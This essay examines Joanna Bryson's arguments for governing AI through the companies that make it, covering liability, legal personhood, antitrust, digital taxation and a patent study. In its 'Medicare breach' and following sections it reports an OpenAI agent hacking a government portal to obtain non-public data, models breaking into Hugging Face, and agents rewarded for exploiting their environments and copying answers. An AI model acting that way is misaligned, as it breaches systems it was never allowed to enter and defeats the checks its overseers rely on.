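# Joanna Bryson on regulating technology companies and concentrated digital power

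## Bryson's claim that governing AI means governing its makers

Joanna Bryson is an AI researcher and, since February 2020, Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a governance university in Berlin. She argues that governing AI mainly means governing the companies that build and run it. Her curriculum vitae lists degrees in behavioural science from Chicago, in AI and psychology from Edinburgh and in computer science from MIT, followed by seventeen years at the University of Bath. She co-wrote the UK's Principles of Robotics (2011), five non-binding principles that she regards as the first national guidance of their kind on AI. Germany nominated her to the Global Partnership on AI, an international expert body, in 2020, and Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty* (2026) lists the EU, the UN and the OECD among the institutions where she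 has had input on policy. Google appointed her to an external advisory council, which it dissolved in April 2019, a week after announcing it.

Bryson refers to four EU laws throughout her work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online services, including on recommendations, advertising and content moderation. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets competition duties for the largest platforms. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and Bryson's publications include recommendations for making it work as product law.

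### From the artefact to the company

Bryson (2019), in *The past decade and future of AI’s Impact on Society*, starts by defining intelligence as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time, a definition broad enough to include plants and thermostats. AI is an artefact that extends some part of that capacity, and an artefact exists because people decided to make it. This remains true of machine learning, because before a system can learn anything, someone has to connect a source of data to a way of representing it and design the architecture through which information flows. Even adding a random-number generator, which makes the output unpredictable, is a designer's choice. Bryson accepts the word "autonomous" for a system that senses its surroundings and selects an action to suit them, but she holds that its designers and operators still determine what it does, since the operators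 decide whether, when and where it runs.

In the conference slides *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) treats responsibility as something that members of a society assign to one another to keep that society going. Accountability is the society's capacity to trace responsibility, and transparency is the means of doing so. An AI system can be an "agent" in the sense that a chemical can, by bringing about change, without being responsible for anything.

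Bryson has a practical reason for governing the makers rather than the machine. Legal penalties deter people by threatening what they mind losing. *Regulation*, her 2021 slides for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives status, wealth and liberty as examples, and argues that nobody can safely build an AI system that cares about these things in the pervasive way that humans and other social animals do. Companies are an awkward case because they aren't living things either. Her 2026 slides sort legal subjects by whether they can know and carry out the law and whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans and "many corporations" meet both criteria. Shell companies fail the second, and she groups them with "intelligent law systems". The difference seems to be that an ordinary company has people inside it who stand to lose something. This also explains her interest in monopoly, since a firm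 too powerful for a democracy to govern has little to fear from its penalties.

In *Human Experience and AI Regulation* (2023), Bryson argues that most commercial AI should be seen as "an extension of the corporation that provides it". On this view, the microphones and cameras in homes, laptops and pockets are the eyes and ears of companies and sometimes of governments. She also argues that "value-aligned" AI, meaning AI that acts on human values, can express only the changeable values of whoever owns and operates it. Her 2026 slides apply the idea to chatbots that people take for friends. The "friend" consists of a large model trained on human culture, a layer of designed restrictions, a memory of the particular user, and the user. If two billion people use the chatbot, only the memory and the user differ from one "friend" to the next, so what feels like a personal companion is one company's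 product.

The word "commercial" is somewhat important to that claim. The claim fits a chatbot that one firm trains, hosts and sells. It fits less well when a firm publishes a model and someone else downloads, alters and runs it, because the law then has to divide responsibility between the maker and the operator.

Bryson therefore concludes that law should govern how people build, train, test, deploy and monitor AI, rather than the fine detail of how it works.

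### Against legal personhood

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Bryson opposed the idea in a 2017 paper with two law professors, Tom Grant of Cambridge and Mihailis Diamantis of Iowa. Bryson (2018) says in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* that Grant and Diamantis had far more influence on the paper than she did.

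A legal person is anything to which a legal system gives rights and duties. Bryson and her two co-authors grant that this is a useful fiction, and that legislatures may extend it, in whole or in part, to anything they like, as they have to companies and some rivers. They object that a robot's duties would be hard to enforce. The law could make the robot's creator put money in an account to cover claims against it, but that money could run out. Courts have other ways to punish a human debtor who can't pay, up to prison, but none would work on a robot. The company that would otherwise have paid would no longer be the defendant.

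Bryson and her co-authors use the International Tin Council as a cautionary example. A group of states tried to corner the world tin market through the Council, which borrowed money to do it. When the price of tin collapsed, the creditors were left with claims against an empty shell. The English courts could find no rule that let them hold the member states liable, because the creditors had dealt with the Council and not with the states. Judges seldom look behind a legal person to the people who profit from it, and if no one directs a robot after its launch, there might be nobody to find. Bryson and her co-authors therefore expect that firms would hand their legally riskiest activities to electronic persons. They allow that very careful planning might produce some way of holding robots to account, so their argument rests on the likely drawbacks of electronic personhood, not on proof that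 such accountability is impossible.

In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), founder of the AI Rights Institute, accepts that liability can work where there is a company to sue, but objects that it does not cover AI agents with no owner. Bryson's premise still answers this objection in principle, since some person built the agent and set it running, but that is little help to a claimant who cannot find the person. Declaring the agent a legal person would help the claimant only if the agent had money that a court could seize, which is the same problem as in the Tin Council case.

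### What regulation asks of a firm

Bryson uses "regulation" more broadly than most people who argue about it. Her 2023 article defines ethics as the set of behaviours that maintains a society, and governance as the means by which a society deliberately regulates itself to produce public goods and sustain itself, as opposed to being regulated from outside by famine or war. Subsidy therefore counts as regulation as much as restraint does. Her 2019 chapter describes AI as a technology that governments have so far mostly "up-regulated", through enormous spending on the companies and universities that develop it. She concludes that nobody is proposing to introduce regulation to AI, because it has always had a regulatory framework, and that the question is whether that framework needs improving. A reader who accepts her definition can still object to a particular rule, but can't maintain that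 the industry grew up untouched by the state.

The demands on a firm are mostly matters of good software engineering. According to Bryson's Bruegel slides, a company should document or log:

- the design of the system, with its components and the processes for developing, using and maintaining it
- where its software and data libraries came from
- every change to the code, with who made it, when and why, and for machine learning also the data and the model's parameters
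- tests before and during release
- the inputs and decisions of the system once it is in operation

Inspectors can then check the firm's work. In a keynote that InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* covered in May 2026, Bryson pointed out that both the DSA and the AI Act provide for audits, and that no auditor will examine each neuron in a neural network. Auditors instead review the company's process, asking whether it followed best practice, which tests it ran, and how it decided that the product was ready for release. She answers people who think AI is too opaque to regulate by pointing out that the law does not look into the brains of a company's employees either.

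A firm can do everything a process audit requires and still release something harmful. Bryson (2026), describing a paper she wrote with the doctoral student Chris Schmitz on AI in public administration, rejects the "myth of AI as necessarily opaque" and also asks that people who work with an AI system be able to verify that it functions correctly. Much of her case depends on the technical question of whether anyone can verify this for the most capable systems.

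Bryson holds that liability belongs to the whole company. She told InfoQ that some people put too much responsibility on programmers, as if each were a doctor with a patient. A programmer who sees something wrong may have a moral duty to blow the whistle, but the legal obligations are the firm's. She compares AI products to cars. If a car has a design defect, the customer sues the manufacturer, even when the fault began with a supplier's part, and does not have to work out which firm made the mistake. The manufacturer then tries to recover the money from the supplier. Likewise, a company that builds someone else's AI into its product should have a contract that lets it pass damages back, though she adds that recovery depends on the contract's terms and on whether the supplier is solvent.

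### The Medicare breach

A 2026 case illustrates the scheme. During a test run, OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, had set an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

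OpenAI's security team had noted the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs, and agency staff found the message about a day and a half later. The direct harm was small. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reported that OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication of access to personal details.

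On Bryson's account, OpenAI is responsible for the breach. The agent has nothing to lose, and whoever started the run is only an employee of the firm. OpenAI both built and operated the model, so the car-maker's second step, recovering the money from a supplier, hardly applies. Services Australia had left a flaw in its portal that let outsiders give it instructions without a password. The agency may owe the public an explanation for that, but the flaw does not excuse the breach. The record-keeping Bryson calls for also matters here, because OpenAI presumably found the breach in August by searching logs of its runs. Nobody had read those logs for two months, so they were useful for assigning blame but not much use for stopping the breach.

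It is less certain whether existing law covered OpenAI. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked if the company had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. On 10 November his government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) described as a response to the June incident. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly.

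A review by government agencies also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This is very nearly Bryson's scheme as a statute, because the model's conduct would start the case and the court would then judge the company's precautions.

### When the maker cannot control the product

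The difficulty lies in "reasonable steps", because a company may be unable to predict or control what it has built. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes a similar distinction in *They can book trips and manage work projects* (2026), which holds that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, and that the harder questions come when delegation turns into loss of control.

OpenAI's own findings partly support the objection. Its models also broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind that incident. During one training run, agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent got into the program it was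 meant to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for finishing the task. Every part of that training was a deliberate human act, as Bryson's premise requires, but OpenAI says it did not intend the outcome.

A penalty can also come too late, because it follows only after someone has discovered the harm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI had taken months to discover and disclose two incidents that it classed as critical. Such a delay is tolerable for a leak of file names, but a fine does little to remedy a harm that no one can undo or that costs more than the company is worth.

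In the keynote that InfoQ covered, Bryson replies that a company that cannot tell whether its outputs are acceptable should not deliver the product. This moves the decision to before release, when the company still has control. Ignorance is then no excuse, because releasing something you cannot check is a choice, much like adding the random-number generator. I find this hard to fault as an answer about blame.

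Bryson's claim is weaker on control. Bryson and Theodorou maintain that the legal and technological problems of keeping control of AI are "fairly well understood", and that society lacks the social and political will to assign accountability. Bryson makes the same argument in a new chapter, which Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026) summarised three weeks before the Medicare breach. OpenAI's experience makes the argument look too confident for the most capable agents. However, some of what went wrong was ordinary engineering, which supports her view. A firm can monitor an agent's web traffic while it runs, and can deny unrestricted internet access to an agent that lacks the usual safeguards.

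Bryson takes her standard of care from product law, which requires companies to exercise due diligence and follow best practice. She says in *Human Experience and AI Regulation* that the sector establishes best practice in cooperation with justice departments, and she counts this as a strength because the rules keep up with the technology. But if no company in the sector can reliably control its agents, best practice may fall well short of safe, and a firm could follow it and still cause the harm.

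The Medicare agent exposes a more specific gap in Bryson's rule, which covers when a company should not deliver a product. OpenAI had not delivered this agent to anybody. The harm occurred during a test, which is how a company finds out whether outputs are acceptable. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a growing dispute in Europe over who should answer for harm during testing and before commercial deployment, and over the gap the EU left when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

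Bryson's wider principle does cover this case, since she lists training and testing among the things law should govern. A natural extension of her rule about delivery would apply it when a company lets a model act on other people's systems, whether or not the company has a customer. The company would then need evidence about the model's behaviour before running some of the tests that produce such evidence, so it would first have to gather some in closed environments. Her rule doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

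## Monopoly power and her remedies: antitrust, utility rules and tax

Liability and audits work only if a government can make a company comply. Bryson therefore treats the size of technology firms more as a political problem than an economic one. She takes much of her history of antitrust from Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor and author of *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). In her chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, she writes that Americans invented antitrust in the late 1800s because they feared that some individuals were becoming too powerful for a democracy to govern. New technologies had made it easier to run a business at a distance, and power had gathered around the people who controlled them. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, in 1890.

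Bryson writes in her Bruegel slides that someone has to be best, and that this is no crime. But she argues that a firm that is "too big" has a special obligation to show that it isn't abusing its position, which she compares to the offside rule in sport. In her account, the test for "too big" was originally danger to democracy, then weakened to economic inefficiency, and then to the effect on prices. This last test is the consumer welfare standard, which holds that antitrust should act only where a firm harms consumers, chiefly through higher prices. Its best-known advocates belonged to the Chicago School of law and economics.

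Bryson says the Allies made Germany and Japan adopt antitrust law after 1945 because they believed that a company that becomes too powerful either takes over the government or is taken over by it, and that both lead to autocracy. In 2025 she suggested that "company" should perhaps be "sector", citing the oil states, Britain's finance industry and the US technology industry. If that is right, break-ups are less useful, because splitting one firm into five leaves the sector as rich as before, and the five can still lobby together.

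### Did monopolies help dictators?

In *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), the Michigan law professor Daniel Crane examined business histories and the records of the US occupation of Germany. He found that German big business mostly did not support Hitler before he became chancellor in January 1933, but that the extreme concentration of industry then helped him consolidate power.

*De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023) describes how concentrated industry helped the Nazis raise money and direct the German economy. On 20 February 1933 Hitler met several dozen industrialists, and the Nazis were promised three million Reichsmarks. A week later the chemicals monopoly IG Farben paid 400,000. In July a decree allowed the economics minister to force firms into cartels, and in 1936 another made the cartels part of the state's administration, so the regime had to deal with only a few organisations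 to direct the whole economy.

Stapp (2019), in *Tim Wu's Bad History*, disputes the stronger claim that monopolies brought Hitler to power. He notes that the industrialists had paid only two million of the promised sum by the March election, and quotes the historian Thomas Childers, who saw the donation as closer to extortion than to enthusiastic backing. But Stapp accepts that some evidence suggests concentration helped Hitler after January 1933. This leaves Bryson with the second half of her alternative, in which the government takes over the company. The German case also fits her revised wording, because a cartel is an agreement among separate firms in a sector. Crane quotes an estimate that Germany had 4 cartel agreements in 1865 and 2,100 in 1930.

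Crane's own conclusion is less helpful to Bryson. Most of the conduct that concentrated German industry in the 1920s would be illegal under today's antitrust law, so he doubts that democracy needs a significant change in enforcement. Bryson could reply that antitrust law protects people only if the authorities enforce it.

Bryson's claim in *Human Experience and AI Regulation* that the Allies broke up the monopolies and altered the constitutions of the defeated countries needs some correction. The US Decartelization Branch could claim one major success, the break-up of IG Farben. It identified another 70 targets, but American generals and businessmen who wanted German industry rebuilt blocked most of its plans, and it had effectively closed by 1949. Segreto and Wubs (2014) describe the Americans imposing their policy on a less enthusiastic Britain and France. The lasting rules were ordinary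 statutes, which Japan passed in 1947 and West Germany in 1957.

### United States v. Microsoft

The US government sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting the monopoly of its Windows operating system. Much of the case concerned a web browser made by a smaller firm, Netscape. In *Competition and the industrial challenge for the digital age*, the economist Jean Tirole (2022) explains why Microsoft might have wanted to weaken Netscape. A good browser made Windows more attractive in the short run, but developers might eventually have delivered their programs through the browser, so that customers needed Windows less.

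In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to be split into two companies, one for the operating system and one for applications (InternetNews, *DOJ Calls Off Microsoft Break-Up Effort*). A year later the appeals court reversed the order, questioned Jackson's impartiality and sent the case to a new judge (CNN Money, *Microsoft case in brief*, 2001). According to Picker's *Pursuing a Remedy in Microsoft* (2001), the court still largely upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. It overturned the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise the browser market, and asked for a fresh look at whether the company had illegally tied its browser to Windows.

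By then George W. Bush was president. On 6 September 2001 the government stopped seeking a break-up and dropped the tying claim, in order to obtain "prompt, effective and certain relief for consumers", according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Informs Microsoft of Plans for Further Proceedings* (2001). Two months later the Department of Justice (2001) announced a settlement that restricted Microsoft's conduct but did not break up the company.

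Bryson calls the decision not to split Microsoft the triumph of the Chicago School in the US and its first conspicuous application. She has a good case that the remedy was weak. According to a Baltimore Sun commentary, *As Antitrust Case Ends, Microsoft Is Victorious In Defeat* (2011), Microsoft had as much power in PC operating systems when the final judgment expired as it had in 1998.

Her explanation is less convincing. The appeals court's complaint about Jackson's behaviour had nothing to do with consumer prices, and the finding that survived concerned a threat to future competition rather than the price of Windows. The timing also counts against her explanation, because the US Supreme Court called the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription" in 1979 and the government still broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984. Someone who accepted that standard could therefore still support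 a break-up. The new administration and the wish to end a long case probably played some part in the 2001 decision.

### Enforcement since Microsoft

Bryson writes in her 2025 chapter that the US "largely stopped enforcing antitrust" in 2000. This fairly describes how the US treated large technology firms for most of the next twenty years, but it doesn't fit the period since 2020.

The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Colorado led a parallel suit by a group of states, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025) describes the Google case as applying the core principles of the Microsoft case to new circumstances. In April 2025 another judge ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising technology market.

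The Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust agency, has had less success. It sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency in November 2025 because it had not shown that Meta holds a monopoly now. The agency also sued Amazon in 2023, and the judge in that case set the trial for February 2027.

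Bryson's complaint is more accurate about remedies than about lawsuits. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because he thought AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He instead banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals. As with Microsoft, the courts found an illegal monopoly but did not break up the company. The Meta case also shows the harm of waiting. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, and by the time of the judgment the market had changed so much that the agency could no longer prove its case.

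### AI as a natural monopoly

Bryson's 2019 chapter suggests why technology might concentrate an economy. When transport is expensive, people buy from a nearby supplier even if a better one exists far away. When information is scarce, they may not know about the better one. These barriers keep many suppliers in business, and a technology that removes them lets a few firms serve everybody. The technologies she suggests may have done this in the late nineteenth century include oil, rail and the telegraph.

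In her 2023 slides, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, the Future of Work, and Taxes*, Bryson claims that AI makes "any endeavour" a natural monopoly, by optimising logistics and making it easier to grow. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Suppose setting up costs F and each unit costs c. One firm can supply q units for F + cq, while n firms sharing that output need nF + cq, so competition wastes (n − 1)F on duplicate set-up costs. This waste matters most when F is large and c is small.

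Training a large AI model is a big fixed cost of this kind. But the cost per answer is not negligible, because each one uses chips and electricity. Bryson stresses in her slides that computation takes time, space and energy. Customers may also want different products, in which case a second firm's set-up cost pays for variety they value.

Bryson's source is *The New Goliaths* (2022) by the economist James Bessen. She credits him with documenting that in every sector the company that invests most in software is becoming dominant, and she labels the inference from this to natural monopoly "my take". Bessen attributes the dominance to proprietary systems that big firms build and rivals cannot easily copy. Such systems can keep one firm dominant even in a market that several could serve just as cheaply, so inferring natural monopoly is a large step. Bessen would prefer large firms to open their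 technology to others rather than have governments break them up.

So far, the market for AI models does not look like a natural monopoly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, and Chinese labs publish models that anyone can download. The price of using a model of any given ability has also fallen steeply.

Falling prices are weaker evidence against monopoly power than they seem, because even a monopolist usually cuts its price when its costs fall sharply. Tirole also points out that in winner-take-all markets, firms will accept years of losses for a chance at a later monopoly. Prices during that period are a poor guide to later prices. Bryson worries mainly about political power, which a firm can accumulate while charging very little.

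Bessen's evidence is about firms that use software, so a price war among AI laboratories does not refute it. A retailer could dominate its market because it forecasts demand from more sales data than anyone else has, even while several laboratories compete to sell it the model. Cheap AI could equally help small shops catch up. The outcome depends largely on whether the advantage lies in the model, which anybody can rent, or in the data and warehouses around it. Bessen's evidence supports a much narrower claim than one about "any endeavour".

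### Break-ups and utility rules

Bryson's remedy depends on whether competition can work. Where it can, she would use antitrust to split up companies that behave badly, or have perhaps just grown too large, and then rely on open competition to keep prices fair. Where one large organisation serves the public better, she thinks government has to do what competition would have done, as it does for telephones and electricity. She thinks some digital services are probably better provided this way, and her 2023 slides ask whether Google's private fibre-optic network is essential infrastructure. Such cases may need price-setting and redistribution, possibly across national borders.

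This division is hard to reconcile with her claim that AI makes every business a natural monopoly. If that were true, break-ups would only raise costs, and the whole economy would need utility rules. Her remedies make more sense if AI creates natural monopolies only in some markets.

Tirole, who won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics for his work on market power and regulation, sees difficulties with both. A utility regulator totals a company's investment and allows it a fair return. But a regulator usually examines a technology firm only after it has succeeded, and cannot tell how likely it was to fail. If ten firms each invest €1 billion and only one survives, investors as a group need €10 billion back to break even, but the survivor's books show an investment of only €1 billion. Technology firms also share data, servers and patents across countries, and no world regulator exists to decide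 which country's customers should pay for them. Bryson acknowledges this problem in her remark about borders but does not solve it.

AT&T could be broken up because its local telephone lines were a stable bottleneck. Regulators could supervise the lines while other firms competed to carry long-distance calls. In digital markets, the bottleneck may move before a court case ends. Splitting a social network would either separate people from their friends or send them all back to whichever part became most popular, which would restore the monopoly. Tirole does not rule out break-ups, but he wants to see a detailed plan, including its costs, compared with other ways of reducing market power.

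Tirole prefers a lighter form of regulation, in which a specialised authority sets a code of conduct for the largest platforms, though he warns of regulatory capture, where regulators come to serve the firms they oversee. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which Bryson sees as Europe's answer to weak US enforcement, is roughly this type of law. Tirole would also require dominant firms to report their acquisitions, and to prove that a deal helps competition when they buy a young company that might have become a rival. This fits Bryson's offside rule, since the burden falls on the firm because of its position.

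### Would mergers pay for better networks?

European telecoms companies say they must be allowed to merge because only larger firms have enough revenue to invest in infrastructure. Bryson examined this argument with Backovsky, Garbe and Helena Malikova in unpublished work that appears in her 2023 slides. They compared capital spending as a share of revenue at ten companies. In 2012 the European and US averages were both about 13%. By 2021 the average had risen to 16% at the six European firms (Vodafone, Telia, Orange, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Telenor). It had fallen below 12% at the four US firms (AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and T-Mobile), which operate in a more concentrated market.

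These figures count against the idea that concentration by itself leads firms to put more of their income into networks, but we can't conclude from them that a merger would reduce investment. A firm that invests a lower share of its income may still spend more on each customer, since 12% of a €50 monthly bill is €6, while 16% of a €30 bill is €4.80. The two groups may also have been at different stages of building fibre and mobile networks. Deutsche Telekom controls T-Mobile in the US, so if the researchers used group accounts, some of the same spending is counted on both sides. A stronger test would compare countries before and after a merger with similar countries that had none. The four researchers leave open whether the European firms can afford this level of investment and whether it is enough.

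### Taxing what nobody has priced

Bryson begins her argument about tax by observing that much of the digital economy has no prices. Her 2019 chapter describes customers who do unpaid work for companies, such as bagging their own groceries or filling in an airline's forms, presumably in return for cheaper products. "Free" web services are the clearest example, since users provide data and attention instead of money. No money changes hands in these exchanges, so governments see no income to tax. The value becomes visible only when investors put a price on the whole company.

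Her solution is to tax wealth directly, for example a corporation's market value. Little would change if only the country of incorporation, often a tax haven, collected the tax, so she wants the proceeds shared in proportion to the amount and value of the data each country supplies. There is no world government to enforce this, but a large market such as the European Economic Area might demand a share in exchange for access to its residents.

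As a formula, a country would receive t × V × (d / D), where t is the tax rate, V the company's market value, and d / D the country's share of the value of all the data. At a rate of 0.5%, a company worth €1 trillion would owe €5 billion, and a country that supplied a tenth of the data would get €500 million. These numbers are only illustrative, because Bryson gives no tax rate or method for valuing data in the chapter or the slides. V is observable but volatile, and it includes profits that may never arrive. The data share is harder to measure. Tirole, discussing proposals to pay users for their data, notes that people don't know what their data are worth, and that a platform can learn about one person from others who resemble them. A French user's data might help a company predict what Germans will buy, and whoever applies the formula would have to credit one country or the other.

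Bryson opposes a tax on robots. She argues that it would fail because there is no measure like horsepower for how many people an algorithm replaces, and because developers could design their systems to avoid the tax. She also doubts that a universal basic income is a good means of redistribution, partly because many supporters hope to fund it by cutting public services. She would rather have money circulate through local employment, and she favours higher minimum wages. She does not want perfect equality, however. Her slides use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. They link values above 0.30 to unrest and political polarisation, and cite an IMF paper that found economies also suffer below 0.27.

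### Apple, the OECD and digital services taxes

The European Commission's case over Apple's taxes in Ireland shows how a company's profits can escape tax. Two Irish subsidiaries recorded most of the profit from Apple's sales in Europe. Irish tax rulings let them assign most of it to "head offices" that had no staff or premises and paid tax nowhere. In 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings were illegal state aid because they gave Apple a selective advantage, and it ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion. Ireland and Apple appealed and won in 2020, but the EU's Court of Justice issued a final ruling for the Commission in September 2024.

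The case supports Bryson's warning about taxing a company only where it chooses to be based, but not her way of sharing the tax. The court attributed the profits to the Irish branches, so the tax went to Ireland rather than to the countries where people had bought the phones, and nobody had to value any data.

A reform agreed in 2021 through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, came closer to her idea. For companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%, it would have made a quarter of the profit above that margin taxable where their customers or users are. For a company with €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit, that would have been €5 billion. The plan needed a treaty that the US would ratify, and it stalled. The other half of the agreement, a 15% minimum tax, became law in many countries, but in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt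 US-based groups from its main rules.

Some countries had introduced digital services taxes on the revenue that large platforms earn from local users. France set its rate at 3% in 2019 and Britain followed with 2% in 2020. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would drop its tax to restart trade talks with the US. Bryson expected access to a large market to give governments bargaining power over companies, but in Canada's case the US, as the companies' home country, had bargaining power too. Digital services taxes divide revenue among countries by where users are, much as she proposes, although they tax sales rather than wealth. Platforms may also pass the tax on to their customers, as Google did when it responded to the British tax by adding a 2% surcharge to advertisers' bills.

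## The 2021 patent study and the argument that regulation loses the AI race

Bryson's plans for taxing and regulating foreign companies depend on Europe's bargaining power as a large market. A common objection is that Europe would only hurt itself by using that power, because only the United States and China matter in AI, and that it should instead side with the US and avoid burdening American firms with rules. Bryson and Helena Malikova set out to test this argument in *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021). Malikova works on competition policy at the European Commission, where she managed the case over Apple's taxes in Ireland.

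### Who makes the argument, and why

In September 2020 the French entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre gave evidence to a committee of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. He said that the US and China were already fighting a technological world war while Europe philosophised about the ethics of AI. In his view, Europe had emasculated itself with the GDPR and would become a technological colony and then a dictatorship. He wanted Europe to build its own AI industry. A month later Alexander Stubb, a former prime minister of Finland who has since become its president, said that China was not going to adopt Europe's system, so "our best bet is to work closely with the Americans".

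The Commission proposed the DSA and the DMA in December 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021. Bryson and Malikova noticed the cold war story spreading in the months before December, and they suspected that some people were promoting it to disrupt the new rules. If Europe copied US rules, American companies would have fewer obligations abroad. Bryson and Malikova cite press coverage of a leaked Google document about EU lawmakers as evidence that companies run such campaigns.

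An interview in The Markup supports the suspicion more directly. It describes Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives telling the US Congress that China would win if Congress regulated them, an argument now known as the "China defense". According to the academic review *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, other critics also think the story benefits technology firms and defence contractors. But a company can profit from a true argument, so the motive doesn't show that this one is false.

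Bryson and Malikova accept that many people who talk of a cold war have sincere and justified security concerns, and they call China's treatment of the Uyghurs abhorrent. They say they have not proved that there is no new cold war, and they point out that several countries known for cyberattacks don't appear in their data.

### How they counted

The study began with a chart that was circulating on Twitter and that an academic had shown to twenty Dutch ambassadors. The chart compared about 200 "platform companies", with no clear rule for which ones to include. Somebody had also labelled a cluster of all the Asian companies "China", so Korean and Japanese firms added to China's apparent strength.

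Even a correctly labelled chart of the biggest companies understates an economy with many smaller ones. Suppose one country has a single company worth €1 trillion and another has a hundred companies worth €10 billion each. The totals are equal, but a chart of companies worth over €50 billion would omit the second country. Since antitrust enforcement can keep firms smaller, a country may look weak on such a chart partly because it regulates well.

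Bryson and Malikova instead searched the database of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that handles international patent applications. They selected companies with at least two filings in 2019 in class G06N, which covers many but not all AI technologies. They then looked up what each listed company was worth on 10 September 2020 and sorted the companies into four regions. The European region is the EEA, where the GDPR applies, so British and Swiss companies count towards the rest of the world. Malikova and Bryson (2020) released the data as *AI-related patents (WIPO, category G06N) and market capitalisation by companies* eight months before the article came out, and student volunteers repeated the procedure as a check.

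### What they found

Bryson's Bruegel slides give the totals behind the article's bar chart.

| Region | AI patent filings, 2019 | Share | Market value, 2020 (€ trillion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 352 | 50% | 9.79 | 66% |
| China | 70 | 10% | 1.46 | 10% |
| EEA | 76 | 11% | 0.40 | 3% |
| Rest of the world | 211 | 30% | 3.17 | 21% |

The article says its market values are in thousands of euros, which must be a mistake, because all the US companies together would then have been worth €9.8 billion at a time when Apple alone was worth more than €1 trillion. The figures make sense in millions.

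China has about a tenth of the total on both market value and patents, so these data don't show a contest between two equal powers. The US is far ahead on market value, with €9.8 trillion against €5.0 trillion for everyone else combined. It had 352 patents and the other three regions together had 357, so Bryson and Malikova are wrong to write that the US dwarfs them on patents too.

The EEA slightly exceeds China on patents but has only 27% of China's market value. That figure would rise to 40% if it included the German software company SAP, which missed the two-patent threshold in 2019. The 2021 article calls Europe comparable to China only on patents. Bryson's later chapter, in the volume edited by Raue and colleagues, overstates this by calling the EEA comparable on both measures.

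The two authors expected Europe to do well because of the size of its economy. In 2019 the EU, which then included Britain, produced 22% of the world's output, compared with 16% for China and 25% for the US. For an economy that size, 11% of the patents is modest, even after allowing for Britain's departure.

### What patents and share prices can show

The EEA leads China by six patents, a gap that one company could reverse in a different year. The two-patent threshold also partly repeats the problem with the Twitter chart, because it would exclude a hundred small firms with one patent each.

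Other choices affect the comparison between Europe and China. The study leaves out most public research institutes and unlisted companies. It makes exceptions for Huawei and Bosch, counting their patents but leaving them out of its market value figures. It also includes France's atomic energy commission because a company linked to it was listed. The study makes no exception for Chinese universities, though *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, describes them as prominent in Chinese AI patenting.

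The choice of patent count matters even more. Stanford SCCEI reports that China passed the US in annual AI patent grants around 2020, and that in 2023 it granted 183,302 to the US's 48,197. So at roughly the time of Bryson and Malikova's study, the two countries were about level on national grants, while the US led by five to one on international filings in G06N. An international filing usually means a company wants protection in several countries, which many Chinese applicants may not need. Neither count separates breakthroughs from minor improvements. Bryson and Malikova note that some rich companies, such as Apple, sometimes prefer to keep an invention secret rather than patent it.

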